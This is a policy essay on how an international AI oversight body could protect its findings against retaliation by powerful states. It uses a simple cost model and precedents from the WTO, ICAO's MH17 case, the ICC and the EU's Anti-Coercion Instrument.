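Suppose an AI body is about to find that a state broke the agreement. The state would lose V in trade, reputation and bargaining power if the finding took effect. Retaliation has a probability q of stopping the finding, meaning the body withdraws it, never publishes it or can't act on it. But the state also loses K by retaliating, for example because it loses business and angers allies. On average, retaliation prevents a loss of qV, so the state retaliates if qV is greater than K.

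Nobody has measured these quantities, and the numbers here are only an illustration. V is 100 throughout.

| Terms of the agreement | q | qV | K | Does the state retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special protection | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| Finding much harder to bury | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Finding somewhat harder to bury | 0.25 | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| Finding somewhat harder to bury, retaliation somewhat dearer | 0.25 | 25 | 30 | No |
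| Retaliation much dearer | 0.4 | 40 | 50 | No |

A modest protection may change nothing by itself, while two modest ones together may be enough.

### Making a finding harder to bury

The simplest protection is a publication date that nobody has to approve. The UN's report on Xinjiang had no deadline, which gave Chinese diplomats months to lobby against it. WTO panels do have deadlines. According to Cato Institute (2019), a panel should normally finish within six months, and its report must be circulated within nine months of the panel's creation, but panels often take longer.

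A reporting deadline does little if states can block the report. A United Nations transcript quotes Britain as reminding members that the Security Council's committee on Iran sanctions must report at least every 90 days. But in June 2026 the United States complained that two members were holding up the report, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Liberia suggested that UN staff should report in the meantime. An AI body could give its staff that power from the start. They could send the accused state a draft, allow it 30 days to reply, and publish the report and the reply together on day 45.

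Evidence is also safer if several members hold it. In July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The Netherlands, Australia, Malaysia, Belgium and Ukraine investigated together, as JURIST's *UN body finds Russia responsible for downing of Malaysian Airlines flight MH17* (2025) recounts. A year later Russia vetoed a UN tribunal for the case, but the five countries kept their evidence. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence, and Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

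An AI body could likewise give several members encrypted copies of its test results and inspection records. Each extra copy makes a leak of company secrets more likely, so the body should probably not copy the models themselves.

ICAO's 36-member Council decides disputes under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The treaty articles reproduced in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* bar any Council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. ICAO announced that this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between states. The voting rule was not needed to keep Russia from taking part in the decision, because Russia had already lost its Council seat in 2022.

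Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. It argues that the convention does not apply during armed conflict and disputes the Council's handling of the evidence, according to the American Society of International Law. A state is entitled to make such arguments, but under the convention an appeal of this kind automatically suspends the decision. An AI agreement could let a finding stand during an appeal and suspend only the penalties.

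A state can also use the voting rule to keep the Council from reaching a decision. Russia has brought its own case against 37 states that closed their airspace to it or imposed aviation sanctions after it invaded Ukraine. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* warns that this may leave the Council unable to decide, because the parties can't vote but a decision still needs 19 votes, a majority of all 36 members. If 18 members were parties, the other 18 could not reach a decision even if they all agreed. An AI body could avoid this by requiring a majority of only the members allowed to vote.

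The UN Charter has a similar rule for Security Council votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes. A 1946 US State Department paper argued that the Council's chairman should decide who counts as a party to a dispute, unless a procedural vote overruled him. Permanent members have mostly ignored the rule since then.

Separating the technical finding from the political vote stops the accused state's friends from changing the finding. The IAEA's inspectors report what they find, and its board then decides how to respond. On 9 September 2026 the board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. The next day Russia and China opposed a call to revive the Council's sanctions committee, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). They could obstruct the Council's response, but they could no longer change the inspectors' report.

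The WTO goes further and normally keeps citizens of the countries in dispute off its panels, according to METI's *Dispute Settlement Procedures under WTO*, a Japanese government guide. In disputes involving the United States or China, the same rule would prevent an AI body from using many of the people who can test an advanced model, because they are American or Chinese.

### Reversing the vote

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, members adopted a panel's report only by consensus, so the losing country could block it. Palmeter and Mavroidis (2012) explain in *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* that the WTO adopts a report unless there is a consensus against it.

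The losing side can hardly block a WTO panel report by voting, because the winner would have to object too. But it can still block the report by appealing to the WTO's appeals court, which has no judges. An AI agreement would therefore have to protect the appointment of judges as carefully as the adoption of reports.

The Security Council set up a vote in the same reversed way when it endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the UN's old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, but could not use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief won four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September, according to Global Issues' *UN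 Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force since 27 September.

Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. They say the three European governments had not kept their side of the deal and had skipped its dispute procedure. A year later, the sanctions committee still had no chair and no panel of experts. The reversed vote formally restored the sanctions, but the two powers could still block the appointment of the people meant to monitor them. An AI agreement with a reversed vote should also name in advance the officials who will carry out the decision.

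### Making retaliation more expensive

A state will hesitate to leave an agreement if it would lose something valuable. An AI agreement could reserve safety research, chips or access to members' markets for countries that stay. If those benefits are worth 30 to a state, its loss from retaliating by leaving rises from 20 to 50, which is more than the 40 it could expect to save.

But a state can sanction inspectors without leaving the agreement, as the United States could if it were a member. So the agreement would have to withdraw benefits for retaliation as well as for exit, and somebody would have to decide whether a late payment was a reprisal or an ordinary delay. The benefits also have to be ones the state can't get elsewhere. Losing access to chips would worry China much more than the United States, whose companies design the best ones. Access to European customers would be a better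 incentive for the United States.

An agreement can slow a country's exit by requiring long notice, and make leaving less useful by keeping some duties in force afterwards. A country that leaves the ICC must give a year's notice, and the court can continue with any matter it was already considering. In February 2018, the prosecutor announced a preliminary examination of Philippine President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs", and his government gave notice of withdrawal five weeks later. The exit took effect in March 2019, but the court authorised a full investigation in 2021, and the Philippine authorities arrested Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague.

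Duterte's lawyers argued that the court had lost jurisdiction because the full investigation opened after the Philippines left. The ICC Appeals Chamber's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026) rejected this by a majority, holding that the preliminary examination was already a matter under consideration. Four of the five judges were under US sanctions when they ruled, and the US sanctioned the fifth, Tomoko Akane, in August. Duterte's lawyer Nicholas Kaufman objected that an investigation could now open "even twenty years down the line", GMA Network reported. The judges required the court to have begun examining the matter before the exit took effect, but he is right that they set no deadline for finishing.

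The rule has worked less well in Burundi, which left the court in 2017. *A Not So Clean Break* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that killings, disappearances and torture have continued there with almost complete impunity, even though the court kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed before the withdrawal. Duterte is in The Hague because he fell out with his successor's government, which handed him over. Continuing duties keep a case open until a government is willing to cooperate, which may never happen.

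The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much easier to leave. A member need only give three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, shortly after the IAEA asked to inspect two suspicious sites, and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

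An AI agreement would need to require at least a year's notice before a member leaves, because companies can release several generations of models in that time. Members could also promise to finish inspections already under way and to keep training records for some years after leaving. A departing state might break these promises, but other members would then have a second breach to respond to.

### Joint countermeasures

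If many countries respond together, each can add a little to the cost of retaliation. Suppose 20 members each impose a penalty that costs the retaliating state 2. K then rises from 20 to 60, above the 40 the state could save by retaliating. But each country also hurts its own businesses, and may hope that the others will act without it. If only five impose the penalty, K reaches 30 and the state still retaliates. An automatic rule is meant to prevent this, since governments commit before they know who the target will be.

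The Chicago Convention has had such rules since 1944. Members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final decision, and the ICAO Assembly must suspend the votes of a state in default. These penalties have not been tested in the MH17 case because the decision is not final.

In a more recent attempt, the EU adopted its Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023 after China put economic pressure on Lithuania, and it came into force that December. It allows the EU to impose import duties and other trade restrictions on a country that uses economic pressure to change a policy of the EU or one of its members. The Commission investigates, and a qualified majority of governments then decides whether coercion occurred. EU sanctions, by contrast, need every government's consent, as GMF's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* points out.

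The EU has never used its anti-coercion instrument. In January 2026 the United States threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, and President Macron asked the EU to activate it, according to the Sénat's *Instrument anti-coercition* (2026). The threats subsided before the EU acted. The possibility of countermeasures may have helped, but nobody can tell how much.

*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a GTPO paper by the trade researcher Lukas Schaupp, explains why governments hesitate. It examines 27 episodes of economic pressure on EU members since 2016. Even the broadest affected only seven countries, while a finding of coercion needs the votes of 15. Countries that are not under pressure therefore have to vote for a confrontation that could make them targets too. Schaupp would let the Commission make the finding and leave governments to decide on the response. In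 *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue that the EU mainly lacks the will to use its existing instrument.

The Commission seems to have drawn a similar lesson about procedure. In September 2026, officials were drafting a trade tool that the Commission could use unless a qualified majority of governments objected. In late November, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that a package due on 9 December would include a way to quickly restrict access to the EU market. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) reports that the EU could impose these restrictions before completing an investigation.

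An AI body could not itself ask for protection under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which covers the EU and its members. But if the United States threatened tariffs on the Netherlands to make it stop funding or hosting the body, the threat would probably qualify as coercion under the instrument, because hosting the body is a policy choice.

### Would the powers still join?

The main objection to all these terms is that a powerful state will refuse to join an agreement whose findings it can't fight. Suppose joining is worth 30 to a major AI power, which thinks it has a 35 per cent chance of facing a finding and would lose 100 if the finding held. If it can retaliate, it loses 20 by retaliating and still has a 60 per cent chance of losing the 100, for an average loss of 80 per finding. Its expected loss is 0.35 × 80, or 28, which is less than 30, so it joins. If the agreement makes retaliation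 useless, its expected loss rises to 0.35 × 100, or 35, and it stays out.

With these numbers, however, the protection changes the decision only for a state that estimates its risk of a finding at between 30 and 37.5 per cent. Either way, states below that range join and states above it stay out. A government that intends to comply has less to fear, unless it expects the inspectors to be biased or mistaken. Rivals may also want the protection against each other. If the assurance that China could not bury a finding were worth 10 to the United States, joining would be worth 40 to it, and it would accept the stricter agreement.

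Evidence on whether strict terms keep states out is mixed. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compared ratifications of more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific duties attracted fewer countries, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect. Provisions for settling disputes and for helping members comply attracted more countries. Other statistical work on a similar set of treaties found that strict terms did deter ratification.

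Even the more encouraging result is of little use for predicting what the United States or China would do, because it counts all countries equally. An AI agreement could gain 50 small members and still fail without the United States. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty, and so would not appear in their data.

The body could keep the powers in by issuing weaker findings, such as describing what it found without declaring a breach. If this halved V to 50, the state would have no reason to retaliate, because retaliating would save it only 20, no more than it would lose by doing so. It would also expect to lose only 17.5 by joining. But weaker findings would deter less. A government that gained 70 from a secret training run would end up worse off if discovery meant losing 100, but better off if it meant losing 50. Agreements can also become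 so weak that they achieve nothing. According to an earlier account quoted by Bernauer and colleagues, a plan to protect the Mediterranean won consensus by removing every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

Other countries could instead build the body without the major AI powers, as the ICC's founders did. They could write strong rules and apply them to AI products sold in their own markets. They would also have some influence over the chip supply, since a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But their inspectors would have no right to enter the data centres that matter most, and a state can punish a body it never joined, as the ICC's experience shows. This approach makes more sense if the powers might join later, for example because their companies want easier access to members' markets.

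States could also share data and draw their own conclusions, with no central verdict. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests works this way. It sends members readings from more than 300 stations, and each government decides whether an explosion was a nuclear test. The MH17 case shows that governments need not wait for a verdict. Australia had held Russia responsible since May 2018, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*. ICAO's Council did so seven years later.

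If the body only shares data and issues no verdict, a great power has no judge to sanction or vote to block. But governments would often disagree about the same data, especially if some depended on the accused state for trade or defence. Small countries would need analysts they don't have, and a great power could put pressure on them one at a time. Sharing data is probably the easiest of the three approaches for the United States and China to accept, because neither has to submit to an international judge. They would still have to let data such as training records out of their data centres, whereas other countries can detect seismic waves from a nuclear test without the testing state's permission.

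### What the model leaves out

In the model, a state retaliates only to suppress the current finding. Governments also punish international bodies to please voters at home or to discourage later findings. If pleasing voters is worth B to a government and discouraging later findings is worth D, it retaliates when qV + B + D is greater than K. With q at 0.1, V at 100 and K at 20, the state in the model did not retaliate. If B is 10 and D is 15, it does, because it gains 35 and loses 20.

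By the time the United States punished three ICC judges over the Afghanistan ruling, there was almost nothing left of the case to stop. The sanctions are hard to explain without other motives. They could still warn other judges and show American voters that the president was defending their soldiers.

Publication dates and voting rules do little to counter these motives, because a government can gain from punishing a body even if the finding stands. Penalties for retaliating could help, but they often fall on people who didn't make the decision. In 2018 the EU answered American steel tariffs with duties on bourbon and motorcycles, chosen partly to hurt politically important states. The steel tariffs stayed in place until the next president negotiated a settlement in 2021.
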